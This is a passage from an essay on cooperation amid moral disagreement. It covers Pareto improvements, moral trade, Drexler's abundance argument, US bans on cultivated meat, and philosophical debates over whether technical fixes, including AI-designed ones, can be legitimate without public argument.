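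Economists call a change of this kind a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own standards. This is stricter than requiring an overall gain. *Value Diversity is Here to Stay*, a book chapter on cooperation among people and machines with different values, uses two players, Alice and Bob, to explain why the difference matters. If Alice gains a lot and Bob loses a little, the total may rise, but Bob has a reason to fight the change. If neither loses, both have a reason to cooperate. The standard respects each person by giving them something like a veto, but this also makes it very hard to meet.

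### Agreeing on the result

Three people can support the same law protecting an endangered species for different reasons. One believes humans owe something to nature, another thinks the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third hopes it will yield a medicine. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on an outcome, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without settling the underlying theory.

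Sunstein had in mind judges, who have many cases to decide and little time, disagree about first principles, and have to go on working together. So they tend to argue at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case. He thought this also showed respect, since judges don't attack each other's deepest commitments unless they need to. The philosopher John Rawls had instead looked for abstract principles that people with different worldviews could share even if they disagreed about particular cases. Sunstein accepted that this happens too, but abstract agreement often postpones the dispute. People who agree that murder is wrong can still disagree about abortion, and legislators who tell an agency to make its rules "reasonable" leave someone else to work out what that means.

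This kind of agreement suits an AI that designs things, because designers work with particulars. A designer can plan a nature reserve without a theory of why species matter. But the agreement lasts only as long as everyone's separate reasons do. If chemists learn to make the medicine in a laboratory, the third supporter no longer needs the species.

### Trading across a moral disagreement

The people in Sunstein's account happen to want the same outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, showed that people can also cooperate when they want different things, and that the difference makes the deal possible. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of what animals suffer, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria cares about poverty, but less, and gives about $100 a year to fight it. Without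 either conceding anything about ethics, they agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor and he will stop eating meat. Paul accepts a small inconvenience and gets several hundred dollars a year sent to people he wants to help, while Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Even opponents can make such a trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They could instead both give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each regards the two campaign donations together as worth only $500 to their own cause. Each should then prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good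 as a dollar for their own campaign.

This trade is strikingly rare given how much people disagree about morality. In 2000 and 2004, websites let American voters in different states swap votes. In 2012 another site, Repledge, planned to cancel Democratic donations against Republican ones and send the money to charity, but it went offline before making any swaps, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

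AI might make such deals much easier to find and arrange. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, and Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* are both named after the economist Ronald Coase, who studied what people could settle by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. The chapter predicts that agents that search, negotiate and transact for their users will greatly reduce the costs of bargaining. In a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) envisions agents that also verify agreements for people.

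Verification would help with one of the two problems of trust that Ord describes, because an agent could check that Victoria's donation had arrived. It would help much less with the other, because Victoria also has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul himself may not know whether he would have.

### Why abundance might reduce conflict

A trade rearranges what people already have. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if AI vastly increased the total. He expects AI to automate research and development, including its own, and so expand productive capacity perhaps a thousandfold. Rivals who understood this in advance would have much less reason to fight over shares.

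The argument depends on diminishing returns. Most people value their second $100,000 more than their hundredth, and economists often model this by treating a person's utility, or how well off they are, as the logarithm of what they have. Doubling your holdings then adds the same utility (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2) whether you start with one unit or a million.

Suppose two sides have 1 unit each, and each side's utility is the natural log of what it has, so both start at zero. AI now makes 1,000 units available to them. If they share equally, each gets 500 units, for a utility of about 6.2. If they fight, the winner takes practically everything, for a utility of about 6.9, while the loser stays at 1 unit, for a utility of zero. A side with a chance *p* of winning can expect 6.9 × *p* from fighting, so fighting is the better choice only if *p* is above 6.2/6.9, or about 90 per cent.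 The two sides can't both have a chance that high, though both might think they do.

With ordinary growth, a side would prefer fighting at lower odds of victory. If the total rose by half, from 2 units to 3, sharing would give each side 1.5 (a utility of 0.41) and victory would give the winner 2 (0.69). A side would then prefer fighting if its chance of winning were above 58 per cent, only slightly better than even. The illustration also ignores the destruction war causes. If fighting over the 1,000 units destroyed half of them, even a side certain to win would gain nothing by fighting.

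In this model, the gain from winning doesn't shrink as resources grow, since going from 500 units to 1,000 adds 0.69, exactly as going from 1 to 2 does. The loser misses out on more, so the result is sensitive to how badly losers fare. If the loser could count on keeping 100 units and the winner took 900, fighting would be worthwhile for a side with more than about a 73 per cent chance of winning. Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* also makes clear that the result requires the sides to face something like a single decision about the whole expansion. If growth came in small steps and each side looked only one step ahead, they would keep facing something like the 58 per cent case.

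### Where the argument fails

Some goods stay scarce even when everything else becomes plentiful. Only one country can be the most powerful, and only a tenth of households can be in the richest tenth. Drexler proposes that people keep their relative positions while everyone gets richer. In his example, billionaires build starships while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. That may satisfy a billionaire who wants to stay ahead, but it offers little to people who object to being behind.

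People also turn down gains they consider unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A nine-to-one split is a Pareto improvement over nothing, but *Value Diversity is Here to Stay* notes that people often reject such offers. A reader of the chapter argued that they are right to do so, because anyone known to accept a tenth of the sum will never be offered more.

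Fear is probably a more serious problem for Drexler than envy. Each side may be content with its 500 units but still worry about how the other will later use its own. If Bob expects Alice to attack, he may strike first, and if Alice expects that, she has a reason to strike before him. The chapter calls this a Hobbesian trap. Drexler thinks technology could offer a way out through defensive systems that don't threaten anyone, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* holds that one side's resources need not endanger another. This part of the argument needs the most proof, but the essay leaves it for further investigation. It also concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

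Whether a deal makes people better off depends on what it is compared with. Ord's trades start from a default, which is whatever would happen without a deal, and nobody accepts an option that is worse for them than the default. If the default is unjust, this protects the people who benefit from the injustice. For example, freeing slaves is a Pareto improvement only if someone compensates the slaveholders. An AI that searches only for Pareto improvements therefore takes a side in any dispute about whether people are entitled to what they have now.

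People can also change the default on purpose. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this would do more harm than good overall, since people would stop making offers that backfired. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether humanity will reach a very good future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) regard trade between moral views as a more plausible route than full moral agreement, but one vulnerable to threats and extortion. An AI agent that makes bargaining easier would presumably make threats easier too.

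### People who object to what others do

Drexler's model leaves out anyone who minds what the other side does with its share. Suppose one side, B, thinks that killing animals for food is a grave wrong, and the other side, A, keeps doing it. B loses utility *k* while the killing continues, however rich B is. Sharing the 1,000 units then gives B a utility of 6.2 − *k*. If B fights and wins, it gets 6.9 and can stop the killing. If it loses, it gets −*k*. B therefore does better by fighting, which could mean a campaign for a ban or a war, when its chance of winning is above 6.2/(6.9 + *k*).

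| Cost to B of the practice (*k*) | B's utility if the sides share | Fighting pays B above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 79% |
| 10 | −3.8 | 37% |

If the practice stays as it is, abundance still makes B better off than before. But richer people may eat more meat. If the killing grows tenfold and *k* rises from 1 to 10, B's utility falls from −1 to −3.8, so B would rather everyone had stayed poor. Abundance is then not a Pareto improvement, and B has good reason to fight even as the weaker side.

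B might offer a moral trade instead. With *k* at 1, it would give up to 316 of its 500 units, or 63 per cent, to end the practice. It would have given up the same share when it had a single unit, so in this model abundance doesn't make the deal easier. Some people in B's position would refuse to trade at all, because they think nobody should be paid to stop doing wrong or that no amount of wealth makes up for it.

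If a good substitute lets A have the same meal without the killing, *k* falls towards zero and the threshold goes back up towards 90 per cent, an effect that wealth cannot have. Cultivated meat is an attempt at such a substitute.

### Cultivated meat

The Californian company Upside Foods grows chicken meat from stored embryonic cells in a vessel that supplies the nutrients they would get in a bird's body, then shapes it into something like a boneless cutlet. Its founder, Uma Valeti, testified that the aim was to make meat that avoids the ethical, environmental and health concerns about conventional meat. US regulators cleared the product in 2023, and DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026) reports that Upside began selling it that July, becoming the first company to sell cultivated meat or poultry in the country. The product would let people keep eating meat while reducing the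 slaughter that critics object to.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, Florida banned cultivated meat. Making or selling it there is a misdemeanour, and restaurants that sell it risk losing their permits and paying up to $5,000 per violation. Alabama, Mississippi, Indiana, Montana and Nebraska followed with bans. Mississippi lawmakers voted unanimously for penalties of up to $500 and three months in jail, according to Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*. Texas imposed a two-year moratorium in September 2025. Species Unite's *Another US state bans cultivated meat* reports that South Dakota became the eighth state, with a five-year moratorium from July 2026, after its governor vetoed a permanent ban.

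Other states have stopped short of a ban. Christopherson of the National Agricultural Law Center notes that Iowa only forbids school districts, community colleges and public universities from buying cultivated meat. RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* reports that 23 states have specific labelling rules for alternative proteins, and that in 2026 Mississippi also became the first to ban cultivated dairy. Abroad, Italy has a national ban, while shops in the United Kingdom could be selling cultivated meat in 2027.

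Supporters of the bans gave several reasons, of which the economic one is most relevant to Drexler's argument. A leading sponsor of the Texas law said on the House floor that its goal was to "protect our agriculture industry", according to the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represent the companies suing the state. Florida policymakers mentioned the threat to the state's agriculture and called the product experimental. Upside notes in its complaint that when Florida passed the law, it cited no concern that cultivated meat was less healthy or safe. Nebraska's law classes the product as "adulterated", so selling it counts as a deceptive trade practice, as CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026) explains. Italy acted to protect tradition.

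Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida gave a different reason, that he was protecting consumers from a plan by "the global elite" to force people to eat meat grown in a petri dish, or insects. Upside wasn't forcing anyone to eat anything, but someone could reasonably hold the worry behind this conspiracy theory, because a good substitute makes it easier to prohibit the original later. Opponents of embryo research, for example, argued that reprogrammed skin cells meant nobody needed embryos any more. A rancher who expects cheap cultivated meat to lead to a ban on slaughter has the same motive to strike first as Bob in the Hobbesian trap.

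Judges have so far left the bans in place. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend Florida's. Upside had argued that the federal poultry inspection law overrides state bans. Writing for the court in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, Brasher (2026) held that the federal law covers Upside's ingredients, premises, facilities and operations, and that a ban on the product doesn't regulate any of these. He compared the ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal* (2026) reports. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat* explains that Upside can still pursue its other claim, that Florida is discriminating against out-of-state businesses. A similar claim against Texas survived a motion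 to dismiss in January, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban* (2026).

We can learn little from this about whether meat eaters would be satisfied, because most people couldn't have bought the product if they tried, according to the Quartz headline. It is also uncertain whether every critic of farming would be satisfied. The trial judge in Florida counted Upside's chicken as poultry because the company grows it from cells taken from a slaughtered bird, and a strict vegetarian might see it the same way.

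The bans show that producers were a third party, alongside meat eaters and critics of slaughter. For producers, cultivated meat resembles Weinberg's aqueduct more than his desalination plant, because they lose the customers who switch to it. But Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, found some ranchers speaking out against the bans.

Almost every useful invention costs some competitor money, so if the search had to satisfy everyone who would lose money, including the ranchers, there would be very few inventions. Most people think a business has no right to its customers, so losing them in fair competition shouldn't block a change. That seems right, but it is a judgement about which losses count, and that judgement isn't part of the idea of a Pareto improvement. We need the same kind of judgement to decide whether to count the insult a meat eater feels at the substitute,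 and whether to count the animals' own interests, since the calculation includes animals only through people who care about them.

### Disagreement as the normal case

If a search for options can't determine whose losses count, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) look to norms and institutions instead in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write for themselves. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. Better information can resolve some disagreements, but others persist because they come from incompatible values. A society then holds together through its ways of handling conflict without violence, such as courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise.

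Solutions of this kind can work even for people who dislike the result. Someone may accept a judge's ruling because the procedure was valid, obey a law because the state enforces it, or support an arrangement because they benefit from it. Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt and want AI systems to suit the part of it they work in. They propose four principles: attention to context, customization by communities, continual adaptation, and polycentric governance, which spreads authority across many centres.

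American rules on cultivated meat look much like such a quilt. Florida bans it, California allows it, Iowa keeps it out of schools, and federal judges decide how far a state may go when its rules affect companies elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues expect this kind of friction where groups with different norms meet. They think groups can legitimately assert their norms in ways that affect outsiders, as environmentalists do when they lobby for rules that bind industry. By that standard, activists may legitimately try to ban slaughter, and ranchers may legitimately try to ban cultivated meat.

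This account describes how people live with moral conflict better than Drexler's model does, but it is less useful for judging the outcome. Leibo and colleagues include coercion and the inertia of established practice among the things that can keep a society stable, and these can also keep an unjust arrangement in place for a long time. Someone who thinks slaughter is a grave wrong won't be reassured to hear that each state has reached a workable settlement about it.

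An AI that took their approach to the dispute over meat would work on more than the product. It might look for a labelling rule that ranchers could accept, a way for them to share in the new industry, or a legal guarantee that cultivated meat won't become the excuse for a ban on livestock. Each of these would change the options, as a better cell culture does, but none can exist until ranchers, companies and legislators have negotiated it and agreed to be bound by it.

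## Whether a decision needs public argument to be legitimate

Someone in Florida who wants to buy cultivated chicken can think the state's ban is foolish and still accept it as legitimate, because the legislature had the right to pass it. Legitimacy depends on whether the people who made a decision were entitled to bind others by it, not on how good the decision is. Conversely, a technical fix may do exactly what its designers promised, and the people who live with it may still complain that nobody had the right to impose it on them.

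Sociologists often use the word differently. Max Weber called a regime legitimate if its subjects believed in its authority, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with the normative sense, in which a whole population can be mistaken about whether its government has the right to rule. Philosophers who use the normative sense disagree about whether just institutions are always legitimate. Rawls thought they are, and that unjust institutions can be legitimate too. Philip Pettit thinks a state lacks legitimacy if it imposes a just order in an improper way. People who object to a technical fix that works are usually making a similar complaint about how it was imposed.

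### What could give someone the right to decide

Suppose an AI system designs a desalination plant for the dry county that asked it for help, and the county board decides to build the plant. Some residents object because they think the county already has too many people and the plant will attract more. Political philosophers give at least four accounts of what would entitle the board to go ahead.

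On the deliberative account, public reasoning makes a decision legitimate. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Joshua Cohen (1989) argued that a decision is legitimate if free and equal people could agree to it after reasoning together. In his ideal procedure, anyone may make or criticise a proposal, and only the reasons people give should count, not their wealth or power. Cohen accepted that even then the participants may have to vote, but he expected people who had looked for reasons that others could accept to vote differently from people who only register what they want.

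The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied the idea to whole societies. He thought arguments that begin in newspapers, associations and protest movements should reach parliament and shape the law. In his view, such politics can hold a society together only because citizens expect its results to be reasonable, so he cared about the quality of decisions as well as how people reach them. On the deliberative account, the board owes the objectors an answer about growth, and telling them that the water will be cheap doesn't provide one.

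Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, doubts that argument will produce agreement, even when everyone argues in good faith. People still need a fair way to act while they disagree, and he thinks majority voting provides one. His reason, quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), is that giving equal weight to each person's vote is a way of respecting persons. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Waldron turned this argument against judges who strike down laws. In a passage quoted in *In Defense of Judicial Review*, he calls the reasons based on outcomes "at best inconclusive" and says those based on process weigh mainly against the judges.

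Thomas Christiano also defends fair procedure, but starts from equality. People disagree about justice, and each can acknowledge that their own judgement is fallible and biased. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Constitution of Equality* quotes his conclusion that each citizen therefore has a fundamental interest in being able to see that society treats them as an equal. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* explains that a democratic assembly does this by giving everyone an equal say. The same principle also supports liberal rights and an economic minimum, which limit what the assembly may do. Waldron and Christiano would both let the board build if the objectors had an equal vote and lost, provided it respects those limits.

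David Estlund points out that tossing a coin is fair too, so if fairness were all that mattered, the county could toss a coin over the plant instead of voting. He concludes that a legitimate procedure must also tend to produce good decisions. This is an epistemic account, because it depends on how likely people are to find the right answer. Estlund adds that the case for the procedure must be one that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Knowing the right answer therefore doesn't give a person or a machine the authority to impose it. Christiano can reply that a coin toss treats people equally but gives no weight to anyone's opinion, so it does little to show people that they count.

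On the remaining account, a decision's legitimacy can come from its results. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, used Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Government by the people has input legitimacy because its decisions come from what citizens want, while government for the people has output legitimacy because it serves their common interest by solving problems that individuals and markets can't. Scharpf thought democracies need both. If everyone has to consent, people with conflicting preferences may block any effective solution, but a majority that is free to act can abuse a minority.

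Joseph Raz's theory gives even more weight to results. He held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than following their own judgement would. Marmor explains in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that this can happen because the authority knows more or because it is better placed to solve a collective action problem, in which people do badly by acting separately. On this view, the board might not need to consult anyone, so long as the residents do better by accepting its decision. This account is the most favourable of the four to technical fixes, but it is also the hardest to use in a dispute about values, because the residents disagree about what doing better would be.

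### The objection in four steps

A deliberative democrat could object to routing around disagreements as follows:

1. To bind people by a decision, one must give them reasons that they can assess and contest.
2. A technical fix imposed on a contested problem binds the people who live with it.
3. Routing around the dispute skips those reasons.
4. So routing around a dispute over a contested problem is illegitimate.

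Step 1 states the deliberative account, so people who hold another account of legitimacy will not accept it as it stands. Waldron would say it was enough that the objectors had votes, and Raz would say good results were enough. Even philosophers who think coercion requires public reasons often ask for less than Step 1 does. Rawls applied the requirement mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so it would cover few decisions about water plants. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier think reasonable people need only converge on the same decision, each for their own reasons. An option that everyone prefers by their own standards would pass this test without any public argument.

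A weaker version of step 1 has much wider support. It requires only that people have a way to challenge decisions that bind them and perhaps get them reversed. In Waldron's account, a majority can change its mind at a later vote, and Scharpf relies on elections to remove governments that serve the public badly.

Step 2 is false for a fix that people can ignore. Cultivated chicken in a shop doesn't bind anyone, since customers who dislike it can buy ordinary chicken. By contrast, putting particles in the stratosphere would dim the sun for everyone, including people who voted against it or had no vote. Many fixes fall between these two. Residents of the dry county who distrust the plant might buy bottled water, but they would still pay for the plant through their taxes and live with the growth it brings.

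A physical change can leave people less choice than a law does. A passenger could break a rule against riding on the outside of a streetcar, but couldn't ride there once engineers had removed the running board. So even the particles might bind people, though they don't order anyone to do anything. Someone might disagree by citing the philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose work gives the objection much of its force. She bases the duty to give reasons on coercion by law. She thinks everyone subject to a decision should have a say in it, but rejects the wider principle that everyone affected by it should.

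A fix binds people in the relevant sense when they can't reasonably avoid it and someone in authority has chosen it for them. Being unable to avoid a change isn't enough. If shoppers liked cultivated chicken so much that the last chicken farm closed, anyone who still wanted farmed chicken would be unable to get it, yet few people think shoppers owe each other a public justification for what they buy.

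Step 3 is also true of only some fixes. William Hurlbut's plan for stem cells without embryos was a way to avoid a public argument, but he presented it to a public council and in a leading medical journal, where critics could answer it. Alvin Weinberg, by contrast, proposed air conditioning for Watts in letters to officials. The county could hold hearings and a vote on its plant. Residents could then reason in public about whether their dispute over growth is worth continuing, and might openly agree that they would rather build the plant.

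A public hearing can also leave out what matters. If the board accepts questions only about pipes, prices and the salt left over from the process, a resident who came to talk about growth won't get an answer. The same is true if the board holds the hearing after signing the contracts.

The objection therefore applies only when an authority chooses a fix that people can't reasonably avoid and gives them no real chance to contest it on the grounds that divide them. Weinberg's air conditioners don't clearly meet these conditions, since tenants could have switched them off. The plan was still a poor answer to the people of Watts, so a fix can treat people badly even if it doesn't bind them.

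### Lafont's case against shortcuts

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) criticises proposals that would let a society skip the slow work of persuading its citizens. She discusses strict majority rule, government by experts, and giving binding power to small groups of citizens chosen by lot. She thinks all these shortcuts rest on the naive assumption that a community can get better results by bypassing its members' beliefs and attitudes. Technology isn't one of the shortcuts she lists, but Weinberg hoped to use it to bypass beliefs and attitudes in the same way.

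Lafont's argument is partly practical: she thinks shortcuts won't work, because a community can't be made better than its members. Herzog, in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, notes that Lafont concentrates here on sexism and racism, which changes in formal law can't defeat unless the rest of society changes too. This is convincing for problems that lie in how people treat each other, but much less so for road deaths, since Weinberg's safer cars needed no such change.

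Her moral argument applies even if shortcuts work. In a democracy, she says, citizens should be able to shape the laws they live under and endorse them as their own. They can't do so if they have to obey decisions whose reasons they can neither assess nor influence, which she calls blind deference. Ordinary delegation is different, because voters usually have some reason to expect a representative to decide roughly as they would, and can replace one who doesn't.

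*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) separates three of the senses in which Lafont's critics used the term. All three can apply to an AI's design. For example, the calculations behind the county's plant might be too long and strange for any resident to check.

The residents' deference is informationally blind if they know nothing about the matter. Most of them defer this way about desalination anyway, as they do about bridges and vaccines, and Lafont doesn't object to this kind of deference.

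People's reliance on an AI system is reflectively blind if they have no reason to rely on it. But they might have good reasons, for instance if the system's earlier designs had worked and independent engineers had run a trial plant for a year.

Deference to the system is politically blind if residents have no reason to expect its decisions to match what they would decide, given the relevant information and time to think. This is all Lafont means by the blind deference she objects to, and a good engineering record doesn't fix it. The trial can show that the plant will produce water, but not that the system weighed the price of water, the fish in the bay and the size of the town as the residents would have.

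The usual way to avoid this is for the public to set the priorities first. Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, would let experts set interest rates if citizens have already settled the goals, such as how much weight to give unemployment and inflation. She says that during the pandemic, doctors and economists could explain the choices, but only citizens could decide how much economic risk to accept to save lives. The county could likewise decide how large it wants to become before asking for a design.

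This is harder when nobody can check the design. Lafont treats what citizens know and whether a decision matches their values as separate issues. With human experts they often are, because other experts can read the work and report whether it follows the public's priorities. If nobody can read the design, the residents can't find out that way whose priorities it follows. They would have to judge it by tests and results, which may come too late to save the fish.

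### Between full endorsement and blind deference

The political theorist Robert Goodin accuses Lafont of comparing an impossible ideal with an extreme case. No real country has laws that everyone fully endorses, and people rarely obey others just because they were told to. Passengers on a sinking ship follow the captain because somebody has to coordinate the escape. Patients do as the doctor says because she is probably right. Voters take cues from parties, unions and newspapers whose values they share. In all these cases people use their own judgement to decide whom to follow, so Goodin doesn't consider their deference blind.

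Lafont answers that she never required full endorsement and rejects only the extreme case. She and Goodin still disagree about what counts as blind deference, as two of his examples show. In the first, a citizen accepts majority rule because of a proof that, under certain conditions, it gets each person their way more often than any other rule would. Both agree that this isn't blind. In the second, a citizen accepts majority rule because majorities are the most likely to be correct. Lafont considers this blind, because a correct decision might go against everything the citizen values, but Goodin doesn't. By Lafont's test, a resident may defer to an AI system because it has followed her priorities in the past, but not simply because it is cleverer than she is.

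Lafont's answer makes her position easier to defend, but it also weakens it as an objection to technical fixes. Citizens need only some reason to expect that decisions will suit them, and a right to demand that the authorities justify a law or change it. A good water agency might meet both conditions without persuading anybody about growth. Yet a voter who accepts losing a referendum simply because the majority voted the other way is, in Lafont's terms, deferring blindly. Many people would call that voter a good citizen, and a test that the agency passes and the voter fails probably leaves out something about why equal votes matter.

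In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, Christiano (2020) thinks Lafont underestimates how deeply people disagree. He describes good-faith disagreement as so wide that it seems to undermine most kinds of consensus except the most abstract. He also argues that she fails to refute "deep pluralists", who hold that people can't resolve such disagreements through reasoning.

Lafont makes two main points against the deep pluralists. First, disagreement can't be total, because people who agreed on nothing couldn't even argue. Second, citizens go to court over laws that a majority passed properly, whereas they don't sue to overturn an election over the winner's ideas, so they must believe that the content of a law can make it illegitimate.

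The point about lawsuits is good evidence of what many citizens believe. The point about shared assumptions establishes less than Lafont needs, since people who share enough assumptions to argue about embryos for decades may still share too few to agree. If Christiano is right, a society that waits for persuasion may never reach agreement. It can vote, but then the losers have to live under a rule they reject. Where a technical fix actually removes the need for a common rule, nobody has to defer to anyone, so deep disagreement is one of the better reasons to look for such fixes.

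Modern governments also depend on expertise that citizens can't acquire quickly. Herzog's examples are climate engineering and chemical regulation. Citizens have a reason to defer to experts, who know more, but they may not be able to tell who the experts are or what to do when two camps disagree. Companies have also paid for contrary opinions to create doubt. Christiano suggests a division of labour in which citizens choose the ends and experts choose the means. Lafont objects that people often disagree about the means, as with health care reform or rules for school bathrooms. Herzog replies that some policies may still fit the division.

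Some decisions probably need public argument to be legitimate, and others don't. Only engineers need to care how wide the pores in a desalination membrane are. Desalination and rationing are both ways for a town to have enough water, but the choice between them affects who pays and how large the town becomes. Experts can safely choose the means to a goal only if their choice doesn't settle something that people disagree about. Somebody has to judge when that is so, and an engineer who cares only about the water supply may not notice that the choice also affects the town's growth.

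### When nobody argues any more

If residents stop arguing about growth once the plant opens, they may have lost something, even if the board was entitled to build it.

People who skip the argument may understand each other less well. Lafont thinks shortcuts weaken empathy and solidarity among citizens. She gives the example of a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. However certain she is, the mother owes him reasons that take his concerns seriously, because only then can he come to follow the rule of his own accord. If they were arguing about his vegan diet instead, she might discover that he was right. Similarly, someone who wants the town to grow might have to explain her reasons to a neighbour who doesn't, but the plant makes that unnecessary.

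It is hard to say how large this loss is. Lafont points to the rise of populism as a sign of what happens when citizens feel politically ignored, but populism has many possible causes. Argument doesn't always produce understanding, and the judges in Cass Sunstein's account avoid each other's deepest convictions partly out of respect. Some ways around a disagreement also require people to understand each other first. Follett had to talk to the other reader to learn that he only wanted air.

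After a vote, the losers know how many people agreed with them, and they can try again. When a dispute lapses instead, they may no longer have standing, because no one has ruled against them and so no one feels obliged to answer them. Gädeke, in *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, describes blind deference as a form of domination, meaning that people are subject to the unchecked rule of others. This suggests that the losers' ability to restart the argument and make the board respond matters more than whether the argument continues. Some losers may prefer a dispute to lapse. For example, reprogrammed skin cells let opponents of embryo research keep their beliefs while fewer decisions went against them.

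People may also be less prepared for the next dispute. Lafont imagines a citizen who accepts a decision to allow gene editing in human embryos because the majority is probably right. She doesn't know whether editing is permissible because it is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks, or whether she can still believe that human life begins at conception. So the decision gives her no guidance about other cases. A technical fix can leave people with even less, since they may not have reached a decision at all. That happened with embryo models, though it isn't clear that more argument would have helped, since years of it hadn't settled what an embryo is.

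The loss is easier to see in the dry county. When the plant reaches its capacity and the board proposes a second one, the residents will have to argue about growth. By then many voters will have moved there because of the first plant, so the objectors will face a larger majority, which the board will have created without ever answering their objections.

### Delay, and people who would rather not argue

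Argument also takes time, and other people may suffer while it continues. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2023), Fabienne Peter considers an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate threats. She argues that legitimacy depends partly on respecting what citizens want and partly on how decision-makers respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do. If she is right, a government can't defend every delay by saying that the public is still discussing the matter.

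Ross Mittiga and Peter have each asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate in an emergency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question arises when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act. Contested problems often won't meet the evidence condition, because people disagree about the goal. Even overwhelming evidence that the county is running short of water may not show whether it should build a plant or stop building houses.

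The rescue of the euro shows the limits of urgency as a justification. By the time of *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem*, Scharpf (2013) had decided that output legitimacy comes first, because coercive power is justified only if it serves the general interest and justice. He still thought that officials could not keep defending their crisis measures as emergency rule once the measures had become permanent. Voters in the debtor countries could remove their governments without changing the policy, and German voters had no right to authorise heavy sacrifices by the citizens of Portugal. The results were also poor, with unemployment above 25 per cent in Greece and Spain.

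The same reasoning applies to technical fixes. An emergency is a better excuse for a temporary fix, such as trucking in water during a drought, than for one that people will have to maintain for generations. This is one reason people disagree about whether solar geoengineering could ever be democratic.

The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse reported in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that many Americans dislike political conflict and don't want to take part in most decisions. These Americans tend to think that people broadly agree about the country's goals, so they take political quarrels as a sign that politicians are serving special interests. They would happily leave decisions to people who had nothing to gain from them.

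These findings are evidence against any theory that assumes citizens long to deliberate. They are weaker support for bypassing political debate on contested problems, where people by definition don't share the same goals. They also describe what people want under present conditions. Lafont recalls that opponents of women's rights once cited women's lack of interest in politics as a reason to exclude them, although exclusion was partly why they lacked interest.

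Even people who want to stay out of politics haven't asked for blind deference in Lafont's political sense. They want decision-makers to put the public's aims before their own, and they have a reason to object if that doesn't happen. The county can respect their wishes by letting them stay at home, but it can't treat their absence from the hearing as an answer to the neighbours who came to talk about growth.

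## Whether solar geoengineering makes climate politics unnecessary

The UN climate conference in Antalya closed on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main decision. The European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to the draft, which didn't mention fossil fuels, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). Solar geoengineering appeals partly because it seems to need far fewer people to agree.

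Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, describe but don't share the hope that "just a few powerful actors" with good scientific guidance could hold off dangerous warming for a long time while emissions fall only slowly. Stratospheric aerosol injection could lower global temperatures within months, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), whereas emissions cuts and carbon removal take decades to work. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, put the direct cost at about $5 billion to $50 billion a year, much less than typical projections for cutting emissions or adapting to warming.

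### One temperature for everyone

With Alvin Weinberg's desalination plant, neighbours would not have needed a common rule about watering their lawns. Solar geoengineering is different because if some countries lower the planet's average temperature, they lower it for everyone. People who disagree about how warm the world should be still need a single answer.

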